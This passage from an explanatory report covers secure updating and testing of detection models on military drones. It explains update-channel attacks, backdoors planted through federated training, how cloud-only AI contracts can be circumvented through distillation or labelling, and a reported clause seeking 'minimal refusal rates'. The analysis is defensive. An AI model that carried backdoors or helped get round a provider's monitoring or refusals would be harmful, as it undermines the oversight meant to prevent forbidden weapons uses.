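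4. The people who approve releases sign the metadata with private keys. Every drone carries the matching public keys, which can check a signature but not create one.
5. The package and metadata travel through the cloud and the edge nodes.
6. The drone checks the signatures, version number and expiry date. It then downloads the package, up to the listed size, and compares the hashes.
7. It writes the package to a spare storage slot, leaving release 7 untouched in the other.
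8. On the ground, the drone restarts from the new slot and runs a health check. The model has to load, keep up with the camera and draw the expected boxes on a few stored images.
9. If the check passes, release 8 becomes the current release. If it fails, or the processor hangs and a timer restarts it, the drone goes back to release 7.

Conversion has to come before hashing because it changes the file. The spare slot uses another 6 megabytes of storage, but it prevents a power cut during installation from doing any harm.

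The edge nodes need no signing keys, since the drone will detect any change they make. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* that an attacker who breaks into such an intermediate system can at worst block the update.

### Attacks that use genuine files

A signature stays valid after the release it covers becomes obsolete, so an attacker can do damage without forging one. The best-known catalogue of such attacks is in The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that grew out of the discovery of security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. Uptane, a related standard for cars and other ground vehicles, lists autonomous aircraft as a possible use.

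| Attack | What reaches the drone | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A model the attacker made | Signatures and file hashes |
| Rollback | A genuine release older than one the drone has already seen | Version number |
| Freeze | The same genuine metadata again and again, while a newer release exists | Expiry date |
| Mismatched parts | Genuine files from different releases | A signed list of the versions that belong together |
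| Wrong hardware | A genuine release for another type of drone | Hardware identifier |
| Endless download | A file that keeps coming until the storage is full | File size |

A rollback can make disguises designed to fool an old release work again. A freeze has a similar effect, but the attacker only has to keep drones on their current release.

Mismatched parts can break a detector without causing an error message. For example, the old preprocessing might pass pixel values from 0 to 255 to a model whose new weights were trained on values from 0 to 1. A mid-grey pixel would then arrive as 128 instead of about 0.5. Both files are genuine, and the detector still runs, but its output is nonsense.

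TUF calls this kind of attack "mix-and-match" and prevents it with a signed snapshot, a list of the current version of every metadata file. A fleet that signs weights and preprocessing as one package needs the list less. Uptane also describes an attacker who lets part of an update through and blocks the rest. This attack fails in the sequence above because the drone doesn't switch slots until every file has passed its check.

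None of these fields can guarantee that an update arrives, because an attacker who controls the link can always block it. TUF is designed only to make sure that the drone detects the problem. Uptane also has vehicles watch for suspiciously slow downloads, but a drone's download may be slow just because a hill is weakening the signal.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

If one key signed everything, anyone who stole it could send any model to the fleet. TUF divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

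- The root role signs the list of keys that drones should accept for every role.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the release files.
- The snapshot role signs the list of current metadata versions.
- The timestamp role signs a very short file that identifies the latest snapshot.

An automated server signs a new timestamp file at regular intervals, perhaps daily, so its key has to be online. TUF recommends keeping the keys for the other three roles offline, for example on a separate machine. The theft of a key then has limited consequences:

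| Keys the attacker has, besides control of the link | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Prolong a freeze until the snapshot expires |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Combine genuine metadata that doesn't belong together |
| Timestamp, snapshot and enough targets keys | Install any model |
| Enough root keys | Replace all the other keys |

A thief who has the timestamp key can also carry out a fast-forward attack. If the current version is 60, the thief signs version 1,000,000. Drones that accept it will then reject the genuine version 61 as a rollback. To recover, the root role issues a new timestamp key, and each drone that learns of the change deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files so that it can accept lower version numbers again.

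"Enough" keys means the threshold, the number of different keys that must sign before a drone accepts the metadata. Suppose each targets key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. If one signature is enough and only one key exists, the yearly risk is 5 per cent. If any two of three keys must sign, the thief needs at least two of them, and the risk is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

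This assumes that the thefts are independent, which they won't be if all three keys are in the same safe. Two people also have to be available for every release. That is easy to arrange for a monthly release but could delay an urgent one, such as one needed after the enemy repaints its vehicles.

### Uptane's two repositories

A fleet may need to send different releases to different drones, such as one model for the coast and another for the forest. An automated server can quickly prepare instructions telling each drone which release to install, but its signing key has to be online, where it is easier to steal. Uptane uses two repositories to address this.

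The Image repository holds the approved releases and their signed metadata. People control it, and it changes fairly rarely. The Director repository, which is mostly automated, looks up each vehicle in an inventory database and signs a list of what that vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both repositories give the same size and hashes for it.

An attacker who takes over the Director can't install their own model, because the Image repository has no matching entry. Uptane also recommends that both repositories list a release counter and the compatible hardware, which prevents the attacker from ordering an older release or one built for a different processor. But the attacker could still withhold updates, or send the forest model to a coast drone with the same hardware if the model's release counter was high enough. Someone who controls only the Image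 repository can't tell any vehicle what to install.

The protection depends on Uptane's assumption that no attacker controls both repositories. A command post that ran both on one laptop would lose most of the benefit. The Director also signs its instructions on demand, so a drone out of contact can't easily get them. An edge node could carry instructions signed in advance, as long as they hadn't expired.

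Uptane makes one exception for weak processors, which may check only the Director's list. A drone computer that can run a detector should be able to do the full check.

Vehicles also send the Director a signed report of what they have installed, with a number that changes each time so that an attacker can't pass off an old report as current. For a drone fleet, these reports would show which aircraft are still running an outdated model and help prevent the lost tracks that version skew can cause.

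### SUIT manifests and signed models

The draft by Moran and colleagues comes from the Software Updates for the Internet of Things (SUIT) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The SUIT manifest combines metadata with a list of commands for the device, such as checking that the update is for this model of device, fetching a file, verifying its hash and copying it to a slot.

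A SUIT device must reject any manifest with a lower sequence number than its current manifest. A manifest can include a "use before" time, and it can group components that have to change together, such as weights and preprocessing. For very limited links, a server can strip the human-readable description from an update before sending it, without invalidating the signature.

SUIT isn't yet a finished standard. In early September 2026, the IETF group's status page, *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, showed the manifest in the queue for publication, waiting for another document that it refers to. A separate extension for managing updates was still under review. In 2022, the IETF published the group's list of what a manifest should contain, *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT)*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, as an informational document,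 not a standard.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing machine-learning models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The signature therefore covers settings and class names as well as weights.

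A specification for the signature format followed in June 2025. Maruseac (2025) credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, NVIDIA's and Kaggle's online model catalogues are adopting it. However, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025, is still listed as alpha, an early stage of development.

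OpenSSF argues that signing matters because the team that trains a model usually isn't the team that deploys it. Outside developers train the US Navy's mine detectors, for example. But a drone can't determine from a valid signature on a set of files whether a newer set exists. A fleet that used OpenSSF's tool to confirm where a model came from would still need something like TUF to deal with rollback and freeze attacks.

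### Three weeks out of contact

Expiry dates are hardest to manage when drones are away for longer than the dates allow. For example, a fleet's headquarters might sign a new timestamp file every day, each valid for seven days, while the other metadata lasts for months.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A drone leaves base with release 7. |
| 9 | Headquarters publishes release 8. |
| 10 | A forward edge node receives release 8 and then loses its own link. |
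| 15 | Headquarters finds that release 8 misses fuel trucks. It publishes release 9 and replaces a signing key. |
| 21 | The drone reaches the edge node. |

The edge node offers the drone release 8, which passes the version check because 8 is higher than 7. But the edge node's newest timestamp file expired on day 17, so under TUF's rules the drone rejects the update and reports a possible freeze attack. The edge node is honest, but the drone can't distinguish it from an attacker replaying release 8. Moran describes this attack on a long-absent device in an early draft of the SUIT documents. A version counter can't stop the attack, because the old release is still newer than the one on the device.

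A drone that rejects the update can still fly with release 7 unless the operator has made fresh metadata a condition of take-off. TUF's rules cover what a device installs, and the operator decides how to respond to an error. An operator might want that condition for a drone that attacks targets but not for one that counts vehicles.

The expiry check also needs a clock the drone can trust. If the drone's clock lost power and restarted at day 0, the file that expired on day 17 would look valid. An attacker who fakes satellite signals could set the clock back to hide a freeze, or forward to make genuine updates appear expired. TUF's specification still lists wrong clocks as an open question.

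Uptane lets a device fall back on its last verified time. This stops an attacker from turning the clock back before that point, but doesn't show how much time has passed since. In the example, the last verified time is day 0, so the drone would accept release 8. A signed message from a time server gives better protection. *Uptane Implementation Specification*, by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, describes a version in which the vehicle sends the server a list of tokens, and the server signs them together with the current time. If the tokens are new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old reply. A ground crew could also set the clock by cable.

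Another option is a longer expiry period. An early guide to TUF in Nmap's code archive suggests one to six weeks for most applications.

| Timestamp file valid for | Release 8 on day 21 | Longest that a replay can hide a newer release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Rejected | 1 day |
| 7 days | Rejected | 7 days |
| 28 days | Installed | 28 days |

With a 28-day expiry period, the drone gets the update that fails to detect fuel trucks. The same thing could happen if a crew member could approve an expired release by hand, which TUF forbids. An attacker could then choose any genuine release newer than the drone's own, and would naturally choose one that headquarters had withdrawn.

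Sending fresh metadata separately is probably the best compromise. The edge node already has the 6-megabyte package for release 8 and lacks only proof that it is current. At 1 kilobit per second, the package would take more than 13 hours to send, but 10 kilobytes of metadata would take 80 seconds. If release 8 were still the latest, the drone could install it immediately from the edge node. In this example, the metadata would show that release 9 had replaced it, so the drone would stay on release 7 and the crew could ask for release 9.

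Headquarters' replacement of a key on day 15 needn't prevent the drone from accepting updates. TUF keeps every version of the root file, and each new version must be signed by enough of the previous version's root keys and enough of its own. The drone checks the versions in order until it reaches the current list of keys. Only the last version must be unexpired, so a drone that has missed several key changes can still catch up if the edge node has all the files.

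A drone can also use expired metadata as a record of what it has seen. VMware describes a test of whether a TUF client still uses an expired timestamp file to detect rollback. A drone therefore doesn't become vulnerable to older releases just because it has been away.

Some developers doubt that regular re-signing is worth the trouble. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls it by far the most controversial part of TUF and says it addresses a fairly narrow threat. That may be true of most office software, but the threat seems much less narrow for a military drone, because an enemy can interfere with its radio link and benefits directly if its detector is outdated.

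### Going back to an older model on purpose

Version counters stop attackers from reinstalling old releases, but they can also stop the operator from doing so. If release 9 starts reporting haystacks as tanks, the operator may want to go back to release 7, but every drone on release 9 will reject it.

The usual way to return drones to an older model despite rollback protection is to publish the old weights under a new number. For example, headquarters signs new metadata for a "release 10" that contains the weights from release 7. TUF allows this because its rollback check compares the version numbers of the metadata, and newer metadata can list an older file. SUIT similarly requires a higher sequence number, and Uptane a higher release counter. A drone that still has the old file may need only the new metadata. This method can't help a drone that is out of contact, and an attacker can't use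 it without the signing keys.

If a new release fails its health check, the drone has to return to the previous one without waiting for approval. The update software can allow this by raising the drone's minimum accepted version only after the new release has passed. Moran and colleagues let a device fall back to its next most recent valid manifest if the latest one fails, but note that some protected environments may require a new installation instead. An attacker who can make the health check fail, for instance by repeatedly cutting the power, could use the fallback to force an old model onto the drone. Allowing the drone to go back only one step, to the release in the other slot, limits the damage.

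### What a signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved these exact files, but not that the model is safe. If one compromised drone has planted a backdoor through its contributions, the build server still hashes the resulting weights, the keyholders still sign them, and the whole fleet receives the backdoored model.

Uptane's scope excludes malware inside a trusted package. In a draft proposal for tracking models from training to use, Sharif notes that signing the finished model files doesn't cover where the training data came from. A signed record of which drones contributed to a release would at least help investigators after an attack.

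Federated learning adds another gap because a lead drone sends its members a group model that headquarters has not seen. The members can check only the lead drone's signature, which gives no protection if that drone is compromised. The operator can limit the danger by using group models only for further training and letting drones fly only with releases that headquarters has signed.

Automatic signing would weaken the system in a similar way. If a server combined contributions every night and signed the result itself, the fleet's most important key would be online, and a poisoned average could reach the drones before anyone had looked at it. TUF prohibits online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install.

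### The breach of the "1001" servers

The best-known attack on a drone update system involved firmware, the basic software that runs the aircraft, rather than federated learning. A Russian volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, makes modified firmware known as "1001" for drones from the Chinese company DJI. It removes height and distance limits and no-fly restrictions, and stops the drone from broadcasting its identity.

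The group doesn't offer the firmware for download. Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* that service centres install it with special laptops, or "terminals", which apparently receive new versions from the group's servers. The group probably did this to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, but it also made installation depend on those servers.

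In early July 2025, the group announced on Telegram that attackers had entered its servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. It told the service centres to stop using their terminals in case the attackers still had access. The developers at first called the risk of altered firmware extremely low. They later said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

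Little of this has been independently confirmed. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* and Shakirov's analysis both relied on the group's own posts, and neither mentions an outside inspection of the servers or the firmware. The admission of a breach is fairly credible because it was embarrassing. The claim that the firmware was intact is less credible because the developers had a reason to reassure their users. Checking one week's installations also wouldn't reveal an earlier change. When The Record mentioned the incident again later that month, in *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025), it still attributed the claim to the developers.

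The scale is uncertain too. The group claimed 200,000 modified drones by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. Shakirov calculates that a pause would have delayed about 500 to 560 drones a day, but mentions that the analyst Sam Bendett had questioned an earlier figure from the group. Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote. He thought Ukrainian intelligence was a reasonable guess, partly because it had claimed a February 2024 attack that left users of another Russian project unable to update their drone controllers.

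A fleet that distributes models from a central server has the same weakness. The attackers stopped new installations, though no one has shown that they altered any files. Signatures can't prevent such an interruption, but they can shorten it. If the keys are offline and each drone checks its own updates, crews can keep installing releases they already have while engineers rebuild the server. Neither The Record nor Shakirov describes such checks in the "1001" system.

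Signed metadata protects the files but not the text on an operator's screen, so an attacker who controls the screen could tell crews that the signature check is faulty and ask them to turn it off.

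## What testing and approval does a changed model need before it flies?

A signature shows who approved a release, but the signers need evidence that the new model is fit to fly. A higher average score is the usual evidence, but a new model can score better overall and still fail on cases the old one handled.

### Fifty errors fixed, thirty new ones

Suppose release 7 gets 900 of 1,000 labelled test cases right and release 8 gets 920, raising accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent. Comparing the two releases case by case also shows which results changed.

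| | Release 8 right | Release 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release 7 right | 870 | 30 |
| Release 7 wrong | 50 | 50 |

Release 8 fixed 50 errors and made 30 new ones. If the two releases were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the overall improvement is probably real. But the 30 new errors may matter more than the 50 fixes. Suppose the test set includes 40 fuel trucks and release 7 recognised 36 of them. If all the new errors are on fuel trucks and none of the fixes are, release 8 recognises only six.

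Engineers call this kind of loss a regression. It happens because training reduces the average error, and almost every weight affects how the model responds to many kinds of image. A change that helps with snow-covered cars might also lower a fuel truck's score from 0.52 to 0.48, below a threshold of 0.5.

Federated training adds another cause, because in each round the model learns only from the footage that participants still have. If no drone has flown over a port for two months, the model can gradually get worse at recognizing boats. A central server can mix old footage into each retraining. A field site can do the same if it has kept its footage, but a drone with little storage may have deleted it.

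### From the benchmark to the whole fleet

The easiest test to run is a fixed benchmark, a set of labelled images that developers never use for training. Engineers run every candidate model on the same images, so they can list exactly which results changed. But the score becomes less trustworthy with repeated use. Suppose developers try 20 candidates that would each get 90 per cent right in the long run. On 1,000 images, chance typically moves a score by about one point, and the best of the 20 will score nearly 92 per cent on average if their errors are independent. Real candidates share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Keeping a second set of images for a single final test gives a fairer score.

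In a federated fleet, much of the footage needed for a benchmark is at the field sites. The operator can collect a small sample for central testing, or send the changed model to each site to be tested and scored there. Testing at the sites keeps the footage in place, but a compromised site could report a false score.

An average can hide a failure in one type of terrain, so engineers also need separate results for each condition. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day and night, and ten classes of object make 240 combinations. A set of 1,000 images has about four for each, which is too few to show much. The operator has to decide which combinations matter most, such as ambulances parked near military vehicles, and collect far more images of those.

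None of these tests is likely to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If one vehicle in 10,000 carries the trigger, a random test set of 1,000 vehicles has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Engineers can search for the trigger instead, for example with a program that looks for a small patch that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many images. This works best when the trigger is a compact pattern of pixels. A trigger that combines a paint colour with a type of netting is much harder to find, because the program has to know what sort of change to look for. The search can also raise false alarms, because uncompromised detectors have blind spots too. Finding no trigger makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

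Simulation lets engineers change one thing at a time, such as the height of the sun or the amount of snow on a roof. It can also test how drones work together, including whether a track is lost in a handover between drones running releases 7 and 8. But a model can do well on computer-generated snow and badly on real snow, so simulation is better at finding faults than at proving there are none.

In shadow mode, the candidate sees the same images as the current model during real flights, but only the current model's outputs have any effect. People then check the cases where the two models disagree. In the earlier example, they would check about 80 of 1,000 cases, which is much less work than labelling them all, but they would miss any of the 50 shared errors where both models gave the same wrong answer. Running two detectors also takes more computing power, though a ground station can get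 much the same result by replaying recorded footage. Neither method shows what would happen if the candidate's detections steered the drone or its camera, because the current model decides where they point.

A staged rollout then gives the release to a few drones before the rest. Two drones making five flights each have only an 18 per cent chance of encountering a fault that appears once in 50 flights, so ten flights without a fault are weak evidence that the release is sound. The choice of drones also matters, because flying two drones on the coast doesn't test whether the release works over forest. A staged rollout also creates version skew while it lasts.

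The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows the danger of skipping this stage. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty data file to its software on Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. The file was genuine and came through the normal channel, and a bug in the company's automatic checker had let it pass. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company had released new versions of its main software in stages but sent this type of file to everyone at once. It later began releasing these files in stages too.

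A drone with a spare storage slot could recover from a software crash by returning to its previous release. A detector that has stopped recognising fuel trucks doesn't crash, however, so it won't trigger that return, and someone has to notice the missed detections.

That is partly a job for the person who approves the release. An approver who sees only "90 per cent" and "92 per cent" will probably sign, but a list of the 30 new errors, grouped by type of object and terrain, gives them a reason to refuse the release or restrict it to certain missions. The operator also needs a record of which model, threshold and camera settings each drone used on each flight. Then, if engineers discover that release 8 misses fuel trucks, analysts can find the affected flights and search their footage again.

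### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose an operator wants to show that a release mistakes a bus for a tank less than 1 per cent of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of *n* independent trials without a mistake would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The release therefore has to pass 299 trials in a row. If the operator decides beforehand to allow one failure, it needs more trials.

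| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A model that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. The operator therefore needs a model much better than the limit, or a longer test that allows some failures.

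Weekly releases would require 15,548 trials a year. If each trial were a separate 20-minute flight, testing would take about 100 flying hours a week, or five hours for each drone in a fleet of twenty. Testing five kinds of terrain separately would raise this to 25 hours per drone, which few fleets could manage while still flying their missions.

Replaying 299 recorded encounters takes minutes, but developers who use the same recordings every week will gradually fit the model to them. The encounters must also be independent. Three hundred frames of one bus from the same flight are closer to one trial than to 300. Shadow mode can supply new encounters without extra flights. If each of twenty drones passes 15 different buses a week, the fleet gets 300 encounters, although people still have to check the results.

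Frequent testing also gives bad releases more chances to pass. Suppose every weekly release has a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent, so none meets the requirement. Each still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, and over a year there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one will. The same problem arises when developers keep making small changes to a rejected model and retesting it until it passes.

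Last week's trials don't solve this, because they tested different weights. An operator could release models less often, or use quick releases only where a person checks every detection. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble what the drone will meet, but an enemy can choose conditions the test left out.

### What the Pentagon requires after a change

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves, and semi-autonomous ones that engage only targets an operator has selected. It doesn't cover unarmed platforms, such as a drone that only searches for vehicles or mines.

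After a weapon's initial operational testing, testers must test any further change to make sure it hasn't degraded "critical safety features". They should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and look for new operating states (new conditions the system can be in). The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new state. If the way the system moves between states has changed, the whole system may need testing again.

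These rules fit ordinary software better than a retrained detector. New weights can make a drone mistake buses for tanks without adding operating states or disabling a safety feature, such as the one that ends an attack outside the permitted area. A broader requirement partly fills this gap by making the military service that owns the weapon monitor changes in its design and surroundings, and work out when the weapon needs more testing to avoid unintended attacks. The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so the service has to decide how much testing is enough.

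Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the previous approval no longer covers it. A fleet might retrain its detector because it has moved to new terrain or the enemy has repainted its vehicles, and that list covers both reasons. Whether either requires a new review depends on how broadly the officials wrote the original approval. The text doesn't define "substantially" or specify whether new weights in the same network count as a changed algorithm.

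Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems that a person supervises don't need this senior review, but they still need testing after a change. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules.

The Department of Defense's directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, and officials must see evidence of this before the weapon is fielded. A weapon that takes six months to update, as the Navy's mine detector once did, could have trouble meeting this requirement even if every update were safe.

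### A rewrite in 90 days

The directive's 2023 text may no longer be current. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

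The Just Security article also notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For such a weapon, changing the operator's instructions could matter as much as changing the model.

Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill, whose future is uncertain, and a House version that leaves more decisions to the Pentagon.

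The Pentagon has also changed its general software rules through its "Accelerated Mission Software" instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that teams must plan testing early and connect operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and deliver software. If the Pentagon applies this to onboard models, every candidate could go through the same regression tests automatically. This would save a lot of staff time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of independent cases needed.

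The same instruction requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records would help investigators trace how a piece of software was made, but they are different from a record of which detector each drone used on a particular flight.

Monitoring after release is less certain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample from more than 300. But the uncertainty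 is less surprising given that the division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February.

Recent guidance on weapons that shoot down or disable drones shows how the Pentagon might speed up approvals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that stops military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials can give interim approval when tests suggest low or manageable risk, and that commanders should weigh the dangers of both delaying and using the system. In November, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version of what appears to be the same memo.

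The memo doesn't apply to drones' onboard models, and a similar rule for them would be hard to apply because engineers often can't tell whether a retrained detector creates new risk until they have tested it. Skipping the repeat review would make sense only after regression tests had shown what changed.

### European rules for aircraft and products

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers models that developers train beforehand and then freeze. It doesn't cover models that keep learning in operation, such as a drone's model that changes its own weights in flight. An aircraft maker could still use federated learning to prepare a new release, but would have to treat that release as a change to the approved system.

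The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EU aviation law excludes aircraft on military and police missions, and most small civilian drones fly in a low-risk category that requires no certification. EASA's approach therefore applies most directly to larger civilian drones whose operations require certification.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, covers many smaller drones. Manufacturers must deal with security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years, distribute updates securely and, in most cases, provide security updates free. Where appropriate, security updates should install automatically by default, and users should be able to opt out. The act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for reporting flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and 11 December 2027 for most other duties.

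Security updates should also be delivered separately from changes to a product's features where technically feasible. A drone crew could then fix a security flaw in the radio software without also accepting a new detector. But the act is about cybersecurity, so it doesn't set a standard for how well the detector has to recognise vehicles.

The act excludes products certified under EU aviation law and products that manufacturers develop or modify exclusively for defence or national security. A purpose-built military drone is therefore exempt, but an ordinary commercial drone doesn't become exempt just because an army buys it.

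### Patches from a supplier the regulator distrusts

US regulators have had to decide whether to allow updates from manufacturers they consider a security risk. On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security. Another rule, which took effect the same month, stopped manufacturers from using the normal procedures to modify listed equipment, even if the FCC had authorised it before listing it. Together, the two decisions would have blocked security patches for foreign-made drones that Americans already owned.

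The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted that block from 21 January until at least 1 January 2027. It allowed updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including patches for security flaws and changes that keep drones compatible with new operating systems. The waiver applied to Class I changes, which generally require no filing and don't worsen the characteristics that the FCC approved.

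In May, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the permission until at least 1 January 2029. It also added software and firmware updates that count as Class II changes. For these, the manufacturer has to submit test results and wait for the FCC's acknowledgement before marketing the modified equipment. Only drones authorised before the December listing qualify.

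Under the waivers, a hostile manufacturer could use the same update channel to install harmful software. Without them, the manufacturer couldn't legally fix a flaw, and any attacker who found it could keep exploiting it. The FCC evidently judged unpatched drones to be the greater danger, at least for aircraft already in use. Class I updates generally need no filing, so the FCC won't normally examine them, and an operator who distrusts the manufacturer has to do its own testing.

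Neither notice mentions AI models. A new detector might qualify as an update that keeps the drone working properly, especially if the old one has become unreliable, but the FCC could also see it as a new feature. The office that issued the waivers said it would recommend that the full commission consider making the permission permanent and extending it to similar equipment added to the list later.

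## Does keeping a model in the cloud keep it out of the drone?

A supplier may also want to limit what the military does with its model. One way is to keep the model on servers the supplier can monitor and never send a copy into the field. In February 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, reached opposite conclusions about whether this works. Both sell frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems, and both said their models shouldn't run fully autonomous weapons, at least for now.

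### Two answers to one proposal

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it supplies its models for classified work only through the cloud, not on edge devices, and that it runs its own safety checks, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses). It argues that a cloud-only agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board.

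According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, an unnamed source told The Atlantic that Anthropic had already turned down a similar proposal. Anthropic's models would have stayed in the cloud and combined intelligence before operations, without making decisions to kill. The Atlantic reported, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, that Anthropic saw the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Mesh networks, in which machines relay each other's messages, can connect drones to cloud data centres, and the military will want to keep that connection as strong as possible.

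The same source pointed out that the Pentagon's cloud programme aims partly to move computing closer to the fighting. People could therefore disagree about whether a server in a command post is cloud or edge, and OpenAI's published text doesn't define an edge device. Anthropic had not commented on OpenAI's argument when Bloomberg published *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) the next day.

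### Changes since February

On 2 March, OpenAI added contract language against domestic surveillance and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The update didn't change the weapons clause or the cloud-only limit, and OpenAI had posted no further change by mid-August. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeated the ban on directing autonomous weapons and applied new principles to the existing agreement. It didn't mention the cloud-only limit, but it was a short summary, so the omission is weak evidence of a change. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the same weapons ban.

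The public still can't read the whole contract. Documents released after a lawsuit by The Intercept include a heavily redacted version with a clause calling for "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the document was a draft. Whether the signed contract includes the clause matters because refusing a request is one of the main ways a cloud model can prevent a forbidden use.

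### Five routes from a large model to a drone

A large model can affect what a drone does without running on it. The table assumes that the provider can monitor requests, as OpenAI says it can. In the last four rows, the developers' computers connect to the cloud, so the drone never has to connect to the large model.

| Route | What crosses the link | After the link is cut | What the provider can see or stop |
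|---|---|---|---|
| Live instructions | Images or reports up, commands down | New commands stop, but the drone may finish the last one | Each request, and access during the mission |
| Labelling footage | Images up, boxes and class names down | The trained detector keeps working | The images, and any further labelling |
| Synthetic data | Descriptions up, artificial images down | The trained detector keeps working | The descriptions, and any further images |
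| Distillation | Many inputs up, the large model's outputs down | The small model keeps working | The number and pattern of requests, and how detailed the outputs are |
| Writing onboard software | Specifications up, code down | The code keeps running | The request and the code, but not where the code runs |

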